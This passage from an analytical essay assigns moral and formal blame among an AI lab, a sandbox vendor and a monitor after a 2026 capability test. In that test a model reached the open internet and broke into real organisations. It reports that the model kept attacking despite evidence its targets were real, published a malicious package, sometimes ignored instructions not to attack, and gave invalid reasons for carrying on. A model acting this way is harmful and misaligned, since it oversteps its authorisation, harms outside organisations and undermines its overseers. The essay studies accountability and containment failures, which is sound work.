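The table applies van de Poel and colleagues' conditions to the internet connection that Irregular's environment left open. It uses Anthropic as the lab because Anthropic has published the most. It also treats each company as a single party, which is a disputed assumption.

| Condition | Irregular | Anthropic | The model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Yes, if companies can bear blame | Yes, on the same assumption | Disputed, and no legal system recognises it |
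| Causation | Built the environment with the open connection | Ran an unfiltered model there, with no stated limits on targets | Carried out the break-ins |
| Knowledge | Says the access was unintentional, but could have inspected its own network | Believed the test was offline, but could have tested the connection or read the logs | Had evidence that its targets were real |
| Freedom | Could have closed the connection | Could have checked first or postponed the run | Stopped in some runs and not in others |
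| Wrongdoing | Did not isolate the test as a builder should | Did not make sure of the containment on which its test relied | None, unless it has moral duties of its own |

Causation and freedom are easy to establish for both companies. Nobody forced Irregular to leave the connection open or Anthropic to begin the runs. A release date may have put people under pressure, but Thompson is right that officials who say "I had no choice" usually mean they disliked their options.

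As far as their brief statements show, OpenAI, Meta and Google were in a position similar to Anthropic's. Each could have tested the connection its own models used. Each helped cause only what its own models did, so sharing a vendor does not make one lab responsible for another's fault. As with Hugging Face, any weaknesses in the affected companies' own security were also causes, but they do not excuse any of the testers.

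That leaves knowledge and wrongdoing, which two of the usual excuses try to defeat. Another excuse shifts attention to the model.

### "We did not know"

*Is Ignorance of Climate Change Culpable?* gives the usual principle that people are plausibly not to blame for a bad outcome if they did not know, and could not have known, that their action would cause it. The companies appear to meet only the first condition, since Anthropic had the evidence in its own transcripts and Irregular could examine its own network at any time.

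But *could have known* is a loose standard, since people could find out a great many things if they kept checking. Thompson narrows it by asking how the ignorance came about. Ignorance is no excuse if it is deliberate, as when executives arrange not to hear bad news, or negligent, as when they fail to find out something their job requires them to know. The standard of care should rise with the importance of what could go wrong. Executives can also be to blame for a particular mistake they did not foresee if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely.

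In the tests, Irregular and Anthropic perhaps could not have predicted that a model would publish a malicious package or attack a company because of its name. But badly configured networks are among the most common faults in computing, and both companies knew that the model was there to attack whatever it could reach. They could see why the connection needed checking without predicting the details.

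Some philosophers would be more forgiving. Holly Smith's *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) traces blame for acting in ignorance back to an earlier act, such as a doctor's failure to read a journal, that left the person ignorant. Gideon Rosen went further in *Skepticism about Moral Responsibility* (2004), arguing that the earlier failure is blameworthy only if the person knew it was wrong or if it resulted from a still earlier blameworthy failure. Blame therefore requires that someone knowingly did wrong at the start of the chain, and we can seldom be confident that anyone did. On this view, an engineer who never thought of testing the connection may be blameless, and so may the manager who never thought of telling the engineer to test it.

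Rosen's argument is a good reason to be careful about condemning individuals whose thoughts we do not know, but it is much less persuasive for organisations that run hacking tests. Their job includes finding out whether the test is sealed, and if nobody there thinks to check, they have failed to do the job they accepted. If not thinking of it were an excuse, testers would be easier to excuse the less thought they gave to their work.

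The excuse also weakens as reports accumulate. AECL's disbelief may have been understandable after the first report of an injured patient, but much less so after several. Anthropic received no such complaints before July, because the affected organisations it first reached had not noticed the intrusions, so its ignorance was less stubborn than AECL's. But a lab has more reason to read its own logs when its victims are unlikely to notice the harm and warn it.

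Real limits to knowledge would be a better defence. *Gone with the Wind*, a paper on contamination by genetically modified crops, considers a farmer who plants a crop that later turns out to be harmful. Limited knowledge makes foresight, wrongdoing and causation hard to judge. Anthropic could have checked its own files, whereas the farmer may have had nowhere to look for the answer.

### "The other party was meant to check"

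Dividing work between companies would be pointless if each had to redo everything the other did, so relying on a partner is often reasonable. A lab may hire a vendor because the vendor knows more about building sandboxes. But this excuse can also lead to the epistemic void described above, where each party points to the other and nobody has checked.

The strength of the excuse depends on why Anthropic relied on Irregular. It would be fairly good if Irregular had confirmed in writing, for each exercise, that the environment was offline, but poor if Anthropic's staff had merely assumed so because earlier tests had been. Neither company has published the messages that would settle this. But Anthropic's talk of a "misunderstanding" and Irregular's promise of clearer documentation are hard to reconcile with the certainty that an epistemic void requires.

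Even a written assurance would not have justified complete confidence, because vendors make mistakes. A connection test takes little effort, so the lab would have been blameless only if it had good grounds for treating the chance of an error as zero.

This excuse is even weaker for Irregular, because a customer's failure to inspect a sandbox does not relieve the builder of the job of building it properly. Irregular could say that it expected the labs to watch their own models' logs. That argument has some force for monitoring, since each side could expect the other to do it, but it does not excuse the connection itself.

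One party's fault can still affect what we may blame another for. *Being implicated*, a paper on guilt and indignation over outcomes, describes a group of boat owners who pour enough solvent into a lake to kill the fish many times over, because a normally reliable source told them it was harmless. Adam, who knows it is toxic, adds a small amount that makes no difference. The paper argues that we can fittingly resent Adam's recklessness but not hold the death of the fish against him. If everyone in the group had been culpable, we could hold it against each of them.

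The lab and Irregular can both be to blame for the break-in itself. Adam was guilty of carelessness but not of the break-in. His case differs from the lab's because his solvent made no difference, while a check by the lab would have prevented the harm. The lab also cannot argue that it was the only careless party, since Irregular was at fault too.

Ryan and colleagues suggest that a safety case could make reliance on others easier to defend. Engineers of dangerous systems often write one to argue that a system is acceptably safe and to set out who is responsible for keeping it so. People can learn their duties from it before an accident, and can use it afterwards to show that they carried them out. Anyone writing a safety case for the Irregular tests would have had to state who had confirmed that the sandbox was closed, and might well have discovered that nobody had.

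### "The model did it"

Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming a bullet for a shooting. The bullet plays an active part in the death but intends nothing. Cooper and colleagues apply the comparison to machine learning, where a system may be said to choose but lacks the deliberate intention that moral agency requires. *When Doctors and AI Interact* likewise reserves moral agency for humans, who can follow or break a rule and so must answer for breaking it. Criminal law leads to the same conclusion, because an AI agent cannot have a guilty mind in the legal sense (Krook 2026, *The AI Criminal Mastermind*).

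The comparison with a bullet is too simple for the models of 2026. Anthropic's research model once turned back when it found that its target was a bystander, which a bullet cannot do. Models can also produce reasons for what they do, which is close to what Gardner means by answering for oneself. However, the reasons that Mythos 5 gave AISI's researchers were often plainly invalid and favoured carrying on. A model also has nothing with which to repair the damage, and it is hard to see how retraining would punish it. A guard dog is a better comparison. We do not hold the dog morally responsible for biting a visitor, but its temperament greatly affects what its breeder and handler should have done.

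If the model cannot be blamed, perhaps nobody can. Andreas Matthias, who introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004, argued that manufacturers are traditionally held responsible for defects in their products because they control how the products work. A machine that learns can act in ways its manufacturer could neither predict nor control, so blaming the manufacturer seems unfair. According to Krook's summary, Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of what they do. Krook extends the argument to AI agents, which neither developers nor users fully control.

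Critics deny that the responsibility gap exists. Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argued in 2023 that harm caused by an autonomous machine is either blameless, in which case no blame is missing, or indirectly the fault of designers, manufacturers or regulators. They see the real problem as machines whose risks nobody has reduced to an acceptable level. Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) argues that our ways of assigning responsibility are flexible enough to deal with new technologies. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp's argument seems more useful for testing incidents, because it focuses on who decided to run the risk and does not require anyone to have predicted the model's next step.

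A responsibility gap is especially unlikely in a capability test. Matthias describes a manufacturer surprised by a product it believed it understood. Evaluators expect surprises, so the model's unpredictability was itself a reason to close the connection. A gap might arise if a tester sealed the sandbox, had someone else verify it, watched the run live and still lost control of the model through a flaw no one could have suspected, but none of the 2026 incidents happened that way.

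Some philosophers think a responsibility gap would not always be a loss. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* notes that most discussions take the value of responsibility for granted, and its title suggests that it defends the gaps. The case for them is most plausible where every option involves a serious wrong and a person would suffer from having to choose, which is not true of checking a network connection. Ryan and colleagues reject the related argument that gaps are welcome because they spare individuals unfair blame. They would rather make responsibilities clear in advance, which also protects people from unfair blame and helps others learn from the accident.

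When a person freely and knowingly commits a crime, we often hold that person responsible instead of whoever supplied the opportunity. A model that is not a moral agent cannot take over responsibility in this way, so its recklessness does not reduce the combined fault of the organisations that trained and tested it. It can still change how we judge each of them. Anthropic's decision to drop certain training exercises for Mythos 5 is a further fault on Anthropic's part. Irregular had no part in that decision and may not have known of it, so it has a partial excuse for not foreseeing how far the model would go. But Irregular is no less responsible for the open connection, because adding to one party's blame does not automatically reduce another's.

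### A void or a badly divided task

Irregular and Anthropic both contributed to the open connection, could have acted otherwise, could have found the fault with ordinary care, and fell short of what their roles required. Their excuses at most reduce their blame, so at the level of the two companies, this is not a true case of no one being to blame. It looks much more like a badly divided task, in which each company could assume that the other had dealt with the connection or would notice a problem.

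Whether any individual inside the companies is to blame is less certain. An engineer may have followed an outdated instruction, and a member of Anthropic's staff may have read a document that described a different exercise. Each could have a complete excuse. But van de Poel and colleagues' definition applies only if the managers who set up the collaboration also have one. Thompson's standard makes that unlikely, because a competent manager would anticipate confusion between two companies about who does what. The published accounts do not name these people or describe their decisions, so it remains possible that no individual is to blame, but the companies' silence is not evidence of that.

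The responsibility that does exist is fragmented. Irregular is responsible for building the environment with an open connection, Anthropic for the missing limits in its prompts and for the model's training, and both for failing to read the logs carefully. Braham and van Hees warn that such a division is opaque to outsiders and easy to dispute, because comparing the shares means deciding which features of the outcome matter most. Anyone who wants to avoid blame can insist that someone else was responsible for the important feature. Meta did this when its spokesperson blamed the whole episode on a misconfiguration by Irregular.

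Thompson's remedy is to appoint particular people to oversee an organisation's design and change it where necessary, so that if they neglect the task, "we will know whom to blame". He admits the irony of solving a problem of many hands by adding more hands. The overseers need enough independence to resist pressure and enough inside knowledge to spot problems. These needs can conflict, because the people who know an organisation best often have friends there. For a sandbox, a modest first step could be for each company to name one person who must confirm before a run that the connection is closed. Irregular's published list of corrective measures names no such person, as Woodward complained, so if another connection is left open, an investigator may again have trouble finding out whose job it was to close it.

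## Conceptual arguments: is the chain itself a responsible party?

Anyone who blames Irregular or Anthropic is treating a whole company as a single party. Some philosophers think this is a mistake, because they believe only the people inside a company can be guilty. Others accept it, and someone might go further and blame the whole chain of lab, vendor and benchmark authors whose work went into a test. Whether a company or a chain can be blamed depends on what a group must be like to be responsible as a group.

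### Feinberg's four arrangements

Joel Feinberg, an American legal philosopher, described four kinds of collective responsibility in a 1968 article, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* begins with them. In the simplest kind, people who did nothing wrong are liable for someone else's wrong. Medieval English law, for example, made groups of households answer for one another's crimes. A contract could make a lab pay for its vendor's mistakes in the same way. Feinberg thought liability can pass from one party to another but guilt cannot. Hannah Arendt's reply, *Collective Responsibility* (1987), endorses his remark that "there can be no such thing as vicarious guilt".

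Feinberg also considers people who share a fault when only some of them cause harm. For example, several guests drive home drunk from a party and one of them kills a pedestrian. The others were just as reckless but luckier. A lab would resemble the lucky guests if it had run unfiltered models behind Irregular's open connection without checking it, and its models had happened to stay inside the test environment.

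Everyone in a gang that robs a bank contributes to the robbery and is at fault for it. A lab and a vendor that each skip a check are in a similar position, although robbers intend the harm and the companies do not.

Feinberg's remaining kind of collective responsibility is the only one that would let us blame a chain without blaming any of its members. In his example, an armed man robs a train. The passengers could overpower him together, but the first to stand up would probably be shot, so we cannot blame any one passenger for sitting still. Feinberg says the fault lies with the group. The comparison with AI testing is weak, because a lab can check a connection on its own and risk only a few minutes' work.

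### What makes a company more than its staff

Unlike the passengers, a company has a way of making decisions together. The philosopher Peter French argued in 1979, and at length in *Collective and Corporate Responsibility* (1984), that every corporation has an internal decision structure, made up of a chart of who reports to whom and rules for recognising when a decision is the company's own. One director may vote for a plan to please the chairman and another to earn a bonus, but the structure turns their votes into a decision that the company makes for its own business reasons. French concluded that corporations act intentionally and are moral persons in their own right.

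Critics objected that organisation charts seldom describe how companies actually make decisions. It is unclear, for instance, whether the advice on-call staff gave in June counted as OpenAI's own decision under any such chart. This is a fair objection to French's theory, but it would be a poor defence for OpenAI because the company had decided who could stop a test.

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit define a group agent as an organisation that forms beliefs about the world, has aims, and acts on those aims in light of its beliefs with reasonable consistency. Pettit adds three conditions for holding a group agent responsible: it faces a morally significant choice, it can understand and judge what is at stake, and it has control over what it chooses.

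A sceptic could reply that a group's "belief" is just shorthand for what most of its members believe. List and Pettit's answer is a problem in majority voting. Suppose a lab's three-person committee may approve a hacking test only if the sandbox is sealed, someone is monitoring the run, and the prompt sets clear limits. (Pettit's own version has workers who own their company voting on whether to give up a pay rise for a safety device.)

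| | Is the sandbox sealed? | Is the run monitored? | Are the limits clear? | Should the test run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Lawyer | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Manager | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority says yes to each of the three conditions, yet all three members think the test should not run. If the committee votes on the conditions and accepts what follows from them, it approves a test that every member thinks is unsafe. If it votes directly on the test, it rejects a test that meets every condition by its own findings. List and Pettit proved more generally that no voting rule can guarantee consistent results if it accepts any consistent set of individual opinions, gives members equal weight and treats every question in the same way. To be consistent, a group must therefore sometimes hold a view that most of its members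 reject.

The example is good evidence that a group can hold a view of its own, but weaker evidence that a group can be guilty when its members are innocent. Any of the three could have pointed out that nobody in the room thought the test was safe, and whoever designed the procedure could have required a final vote on the result.

### Does refusing to blame companies leave a shortfall?

In *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007), Pettit argues that if we blame only individuals, some wrongs will get less blame than they deserve. One of his cases is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep. The officer who should have checked them thought someone was on the way to close them, and the captain assumed they were closed, since nobody had told him otherwise.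 The official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but the prosecution for manslaughter collapsed because no senior individual was guilty enough to meet the law's requirement. Pettit fears that if companies cannot be blamed, people will have an incentive to organise them so that nobody inside can be blamed either.

Individualists deny that there is a responsibility deficit. Narveson (2002), in *Collective responsibility*, holds that only individuals bear responsibility, so any claim that a company is guilty must translate into claims about particular people. *The Phantom Menace of the Responsibility Deficit* accepts Pettit's view that corporations could bear moral responsibility, but argues that we should not assign it to them because we could achieve the same things in other ways and because doing so conflicts with the basic values of a liberal society.

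This reply is partly right, because Feinberg's liability without fault already allows a court to make a company pay, and a regulator can order it to change its procedures without calling it guilty. Blame adds a demand that the company explain its actions and admit that it was wrong. That demand seems worth keeping when the fault lay in how the company arranged its work, as when OpenAI's leaders missed the significance of the early warnings. Blaming each employee for a small part of that failure would miss most of it, although Narveson could fairly answer that somebody designed the company's reporting lines.

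### A lab, a vendor and an institute

All three kinds of organisation seem to pass List and Pettit's test. Anthropic compared two trained versions of Mythos 5, chose one for reasons it later stated, and then revised its judgment when the evidence changed. Irregular decided to cut off internet access for the models it tests. AISI formed a view of the risk of open internet access and acted on it. AISI is part of a government department, but this does not disqualify it, because a group agent can be a member of a larger one. *The Tripartite Model* (2019), the first chapter of the philosopher Stephanie Collins's book *Group Duties*, gives the example of the House of Commons as a member of the British state.

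Passing the test doesn't make an organisation responsible for everything its staff do. Collins (2018), in *Collective Responsibility Gaps*, asks whether the organisation itself made the difference. A company made the difference to an oil spill if its oversight made some such spill almost certain, but not if the spill resulted from one employee acting outside his job. An Irregular engineer who opened a connection against clear instructions would be closer to that employee, but Irregular would still have to explain why nothing in its routine revealed the open connection for months.

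Collins also holds that an organisation cannot be morally responsible if its procedures prevent members from raising moral reasons at all. This awkwardly implies that a company could escape blame by silencing its staff. The blame would then have to fall on the people who set it up that way. No lab, vendor or institute in the 2026 incidents could use this excuse, because all of them claim to consider safety.

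### Does the chain qualify?

According to *The Tripartite Model*, a group can have duties of its own only if its members share a decision procedure that can take account of moral considerations. The members must be committed to following its decisions, at least as a strong presumption. The procedure must draw on what they say and do, but process those inputs differently than any member would when deciding alone. Carrying out the decisions must also require members to act on the group's behalf.

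A contract between a lab and a vendor does not obviously create such a procedure. Collins imagines two organisations that both want to clear plastic from the Pacific. One starts in the east because the other has already started in the west, and they keep adjusting to each other. Their joint "decision" is still only two decisions connected by "and". "Irregular will build the environment and Anthropic will write the prompt" has the same form, with each company controlling its own half and nobody able to overrule both.

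One might object that the two companies made a joint decision when they signed the contract. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert thinks that a joint commitment unifies a group much as a contract unifies its parties. Virginia Held finds this account of social groups unsatisfactory because it starts from separate individuals who then agree. A more practical difficulty for testing incidents is that signing an agreement in January does not enable the pair to notice in April that a connection is open and change course, and we would want to blame them for failing to notice.

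However, Collins counts even three friends at the beach who talk until they agree on lunch as a group that can have duties. If Anthropic and Irregular held regular calls to settle the scope of each test, and both treated the outcome as binding, the pair might have been a group agent for those decisions. Neither company has published enough to show whether they did. But blaming the pair would have little practical use, because it has no money or spokesperson of its own and ceases to exist when the contract ends.

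The wider chain of Irregular and its four customers clearly does not qualify as a responsible party, because the labs compete with one another and had no common procedure for making decisions about the tests. They did not even form what Collins calls a coalition, a group without a decision procedure whose members knowingly share a goal and are disposed to work together towards it. Each lab wanted its own model tested, which on her account is not one shared goal, just as two tennis players who each want to win do not share the goal of winning. A lab and its vendor are more like a coalition, since both want the same test to produce a useful result.

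A group can be a cause without being an agent. Collins borrows the example of a pigeon trained to peck at anything red. When it pecks at a crimson target, the cause is that the target is red, because the pigeon would also have pecked at a scarlet one. Similarly, the best explanation of the attacks on the company whose name matched the fictional target may be that several labs ran unfiltered models with an open connection, regardless of which labs they were. Collins would not conclude that the labs as a group were to blame, because the group never decided anything.

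Her claim that duties require a decision procedure is controversial, and *Group duties without decision-making procedures* criticises her defence of it. But even if groups without one can have duties, someone still has to say which company should have done what.

### What remains if the chain is not a party

Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that intending to do one's part in a joint act makes a person accountable for what the participants do together, even if that person's own part made no difference. Kutz's best-known example is the bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which so many aircraft took part that no single crew's bombs changed the outcome. Collins, more cautiously, would blame each participant for joining a group that does harm, but not for all of the harm.

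Kutz's idea fits a lab and a vendor fairly well. Both knowingly joined in running an unfiltered model in a test environment, so neither can dismiss the other's part as no concern of its own. They did not intend to attack outsiders, so they are complicit in running a dangerous test carelessly. The idea does not connect one lab to another. Meta took no part in Anthropic's tests, and buying from the same supplier did not make the two labs' tests a joint project.

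Held's 1970 article *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* requires much less than a joint project. In its example, strangers in a subway car watch one passenger attack another and do nothing, though together they could stop the attack. Held argues that the strangers can be held responsible for failing to act as a group. Where it is unclear what an organised group should do, she argues, they can still be held responsible for not organising themselves. Schmid (2016), in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*, points out that her argument requires the strangers to be aware of the moral nature of what they are doing. Someone who throws explosives through a window is responsible for killing the person inside, even without knowing that anyone was home, but someone who rings a doorbell that another person has secretly wired to a bomb is not responsible for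 the harm it causes.

Schmid objects to Held's view that responsibility in such a group falls on every member, though in different proportions. Suppose one passenger calls the police and begs the others to help, but they look away. The group has still failed, even though one of its members did nothing wrong. Schmid concludes that the group's failure cannot simply be divided among its members. For strangers to fail as a group, they must be aware together of what is happening and of what they ought to do about it.

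Between January and late July, the labs lacked this awareness. Anthropic did not know about its own incidents until July 23, and Irregular told the other developers only after hearing from Anthropic. The labs were therefore more like people in separate carriages than passengers watching an attack together, so they did not fail as a group during those months. Their ignorance does not excuse their own tests, because each lab could have checked its connection without help from the others. Feinberg's drunk drivers are a better comparison, although in his example only one driver hits someone, while several labs' tests caused harm.

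The situation changed at the end of July. By August 7, three labs had disclosed break-ins, and Irregular had told The Record that these involved "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". The labs could now see that they shared a problem and that they needed to act together on some of it, such as by pooling logs to work out whose model had done what.

Collins's account fits this situation best. In *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* (2013), she argues that when only an organised group could do some good and no such group exists, individuals have duties to take steps towards forming one. Once the group exists, it has the duty to act. This avoids Schmid's objection, because a lab that proposed pooling the logs and got no reply would have done its duty. It also explains why the labs had no such duty before July, since preventing a break-in did not then require a group. In her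 later book, Collins uses "combination" for a group that is neither a coalition nor united by a decision procedure, and adds that members of a mere combination cannot reason as if the others will do their share. On that view, no lab could excuse itself by saying it was waiting for its competitors.

These duties would not have been the same for everyone. Google, for example, could have offered its logs privately even though it saw no need for a public statement. Irregular was in the best position to bring the others together, since it alone knew which customers the fault had affected. Even if it owed them confidentiality, it could have asked their permission to put them in touch with each other. If Irregular never asked, that is a separate failure from leaving the connection open, and we can blame Irregular for it without treating the chain as a party.

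## Formal models: dividing responsibility by calculation

Several parties can be to blame for the same break-in to different degrees. Computer scientists and economists have proposed methods for calculating those degrees, and three of these methods are easiest to compare on a single invented case.

In a variant of the parcel-company test, again with an open route to the internet, the lab and the vendor could each have checked the isolation before the run, and a third firm, hired as a monitor, could have stopped the run. None of them acted, and the model broke into the veterinary clinic's booking system.

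### How much else would have had to change

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* begins with a causal model, a list of variables and rules for how they affect one another. Here the variables are whether each party acted and whether the clinic came to harm. The only rule is that harm follows if nobody acts.

A party's degree of responsibility is then 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that party's act. A party that was not a cause scores 0. In an election won 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote decided the result, so each voter scores 1/6. In a 6–5 election, every winning vote is decisive, so k is 0 and each winning voter scores 1.

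Suppose any one of the three checks would certainly have protected the clinic. The lab, the vendor and the monitor could each have prevented the harm by acting alone, so k is 0 for all three and each scores 1. The scores add up to 3, and the definition does not require a total of 1.

Suppose instead that the lab and the vendor each left an independent route open, and that either was enough for the model to get out. If the lab had closed its route, the model would have used the vendor's. One other change, closing the vendor's route, is needed before the lab's act matters. The same applies in reverse to the vendor, so k is 1 and each company scores 1/2.

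It would be odd to conclude that these two companies behaved half as badly as the three that skipped a check. Their lower score reflects the excuse that the harm would have happened anyway, which Thompson refuses to accept from people in large organisations. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for the measure, and that name would have prevented some confusion. Other formulas are also possible. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, calls this one "admittedly a naive definition" and mentions 1/2^k as an alternative. With three open routes, each party would then score 1/4 instead of 1/3.

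Chockler and Halpern suggest measuring criticality before an accident to find out how well a system tolerates faults. If all three checks are working, two would have to fail before the clinic's safety depended on the third, so each has a score of 1/3. A safeguard that works alone scores 1. Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on one layer, controlled by another company. That layer would have a score close to 1.

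### What a party could expect, and at what cost

The degree of responsibility doesn't depend on what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate degree of blame, which averages the degree of responsibility over all the situations a party thought possible. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle has live bullets and none of them knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

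Checks can also fail. Suppose the lab's check has a 0.9 chance of preventing the harm, the vendor's 0.5 and the monitor's 0.8. If each party expects the other two to do nothing, its degree of blame equals its own check's chance of preventing the harm.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, add the cost of acting, which can include time, effort and danger. Their reason is that we do not usually blame Bob for failing to save Tom if Bob would have had to die to do it. To find a party's blameworthiness, we multiply the amount by which acting would have lowered the probability of harm by (N − extra cost)/N. N is any number larger than the highest cost, and the larger it is, the less a high cost reduces blameworthiness. If the party had several alternatives, we use the one that gives the highest score.

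Suppose the three checks take 1, 2 and 5 units of effort, and N is 10. Harm is certain if nobody acts, so the lab's check would have cut the probability of harm from 1 to 0.1.

| | Fall in probability | Extra cost | (10 − cost)/10 | Blameworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Vendor | 0.5 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Monitor | 0.8 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.40 |

The lab gets the most blame because its check had the lowest cost and was the most likely to work. The tie between the vendor and the monitor means very little because it depends on the choice of N. If N is 6, the vendor scores 0.33 and the monitor 0.13, but if N is 100, they score 0.49 and 0.76. N sets the weight given to cost, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit is "somewhat subjective", and here it determines which of the two companies gets more blame.

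The lab's score also depends on what it expected the others to do. If it expected both to do their checks, it would have put the probability of harm at 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 without its own check and 0.01 with it. The check would then have lowered the probability by only 0.09, so the lab's blameworthiness drops from 0.81 to 0.081. The excuse that another party was meant to check therefore reduces blame in this model. In Braham and van Hees's epistemic void, where each party is certain that another has checked, everyone scores 0.

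A careless party could use this to excuse itself by holding optimistic beliefs. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore allow the score to be based on the beliefs a party should have had. A drunk driver may sincerely think he is safe, but that belief does not lower his score. By the same reasoning, a lab that never asked whether the vendor had checked could not claim the 0.081.

### Averaging over every order

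When the lab and the vendor each leave a route open, both can score 0 for blameworthiness, which is strange because together they could have prevented the harm. If the lab is sure that the vendor will leave its route open, closing its own achieves nothing, so the lab scores 0. The vendor also scores 0 if it is equally sure about the lab.

*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) describes the same problem using the example of 100 fishermen on a lake where the fish will die out if at least ten of them overfish. Each fisherman expects ten others to overfish, so each does so too and has almost no individual blame. We can't call their beliefs unreasonable, since they turned out to be true.

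Friedenberg and Halpern solve this by scoring the group first. The score depends on how far the members could have lowered the probability of harm by coordinating, and it is reduced for the burden this would have placed on them, including the burden of coordinating. A group of fishermen would score low if they had no common language and high if they could easily have agreed on a fine for overfishing. A lab and a vendor that already have a contract are much more like the fishermen who could easily have agreed.

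The Shapley value divides the group's score among its members. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way to share the gains of cooperation. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". To calculate it, we imagine the parties joining one at a time, record how much each adds when it joins, and average each party's additions over every possible order.

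Friedenberg and Halpern give three conditions that a fair division should meet. The shares must add up to the group's total. Renaming the parties must not change their shares. If a party contributes at least as much to every possible group in one situation as in another, its share must be at least as large in the first. The economist H. Peyton Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value meets all three.

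If we leave costs aside for now and assume that the clinic's checks succeed or fail independently, the lab alone would reduce the probability of harm by 0.9, the vendor by 0.5 and the monitor by 0.8. Together, the lab and the vendor would reduce it by 1 − (0.1 × 0.5) = 0.95. The same calculation gives 0.98 for the lab and the monitor, 0.90 for the vendor and the monitor, and 0.99 for all three. The three parties can be ordered in six ways.

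| Order of joining | Lab adds | Vendor adds | Monitor adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab, vendor, monitor | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Lab, monitor, vendor | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Vendor, lab, monitor | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Vendor, monitor, lab | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Monitor, lab, vendor | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| Monitor, vendor, lab | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| **Average** | **0.435** | **0.195** | **0.360** |

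The averages add up to 0.99, the total reduction the three could have achieved. The orders are used only to calculate the averages, so it doesn't matter that a real monitor would always act last.

When costs are included again, with coordination free and N still 10, the group's best option is for the lab to check alone, because the other two checks would cost more than they add. The group's blameworthiness is then 0.81, of which the lab bears 0.543 and the vendor and the monitor 0.133 each. The lab's share of the total rises from 44% to 67%.

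The Shapley value also removes the strange result in the case with two open routes. The two companies could have prevented the harm only by acting together, so each gets half of the responsibility. Ferey and Dehez apply the same method to harms with more causes than were needed to produce them in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*.

### Blame and bills

Suppose the clinic lost $99,000. If each party paid that amount multiplied by its degree of responsibility, the clinic would receive $297,000. Chockler and Halpern consider a similar puzzle about two children who break a $100 bottle with rocks. If either rock would have broken it, each child scores 1/2, and $50 each seems natural. If it took both rocks, each child scores 1, and the scores don't determine how to split the $100.

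The clinic should recover its loss only once, so the compensation has to be divided among the parties. The Shapley value is suited to this. Under it, the lab would pay $43,500, the vendor $19,500 and the monitor $36,000. No party or pair of parties would pay more than the loss it could have prevented without the others. Dehez and Ferey (2024), in *How to Share Joint Liability*, look for divisions of this kind, to which no group of wrongdoers can object. They also allow weights, so that a court could charge more to a party whose conduct was worse. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* argues that the Shapley value also gives potential injurers the right incentives, mainly because the victim is fully compensated.

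Blame need not be divided in this way, because one party's fault does not automatically reduce another's. The scores in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure can add up to more than 1, which is therefore an advantage when judging conduct.

An older doubt is whether a group's blame can always be divided. The philosopher David Cooper, whose 1968 argument Friedenberg and Halpern discuss, compared collective responsibility to the flavour of a stew, which comes from the combination of ingredients and not in measurable amounts from each one. He would probably reject the requirement that the shares add up to the whole. His position on blame is reasonable, but it doesn't help anyone decide what each company owes the clinic.

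A more serious problem is that the Shapley value can penalise competence. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) notes that agents who contribute more to a task may receive more of the blame. In the clinic case, the lab bears the largest share of responsibility because its check was the most reliable, and the vendor bears the smallest because its check would have failed half the time. If the vendor's check was poor because the vendor had never trained its engineers, that further fault would reduce its share.

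### What goes into the model

All these results depend on estimates that the parties have reasons to dispute. If the lab persuaded an investigator that its check would have worked only half the time, its share would fall from 44% to 25%, and the monitor's would rise from 36% to 49%. The results can also depend on what a party believed. Friedenberg and Halpern describe a committee member who votes against a bill that then fails. She scores 0.073 if she thought each colleague had a 60% chance of voting for it, and 0.125 if she thought the chance was 40%, although she cast the same vote.

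The replay experiments come closest to measuring probabilities for the 2026 incidents. When AISI's replays included an instruction not to attack, Mythos 5 carried on in 12% of runs, down from 100%. If a ban at the start of the original test would have worked as well, AISI's failure to include one would score about 0.88, since adding a sentence takes almost no effort. But that figure comes from experiments run after the incident, and blameworthiness depends on what AISI should have believed beforehand.

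Even with a good estimate of the probability of harm, the score depends on whether it is calculated for one run or for many. At the rate in Anthropic's first review, about one run in 23,500, skipping a check that works 90% of the time would score about 0.00004 for a single run, even before allowing for cost. But one check of the environment could have protected many runs. If the runs were independent, the chance of at least one break-in among the 141,006 that Anthropic reviewed would have been over 99%, and the same omission would score about 0.9. The second calculation seems fairer, because the decision whether to seal a sandbox covers many runs at once.

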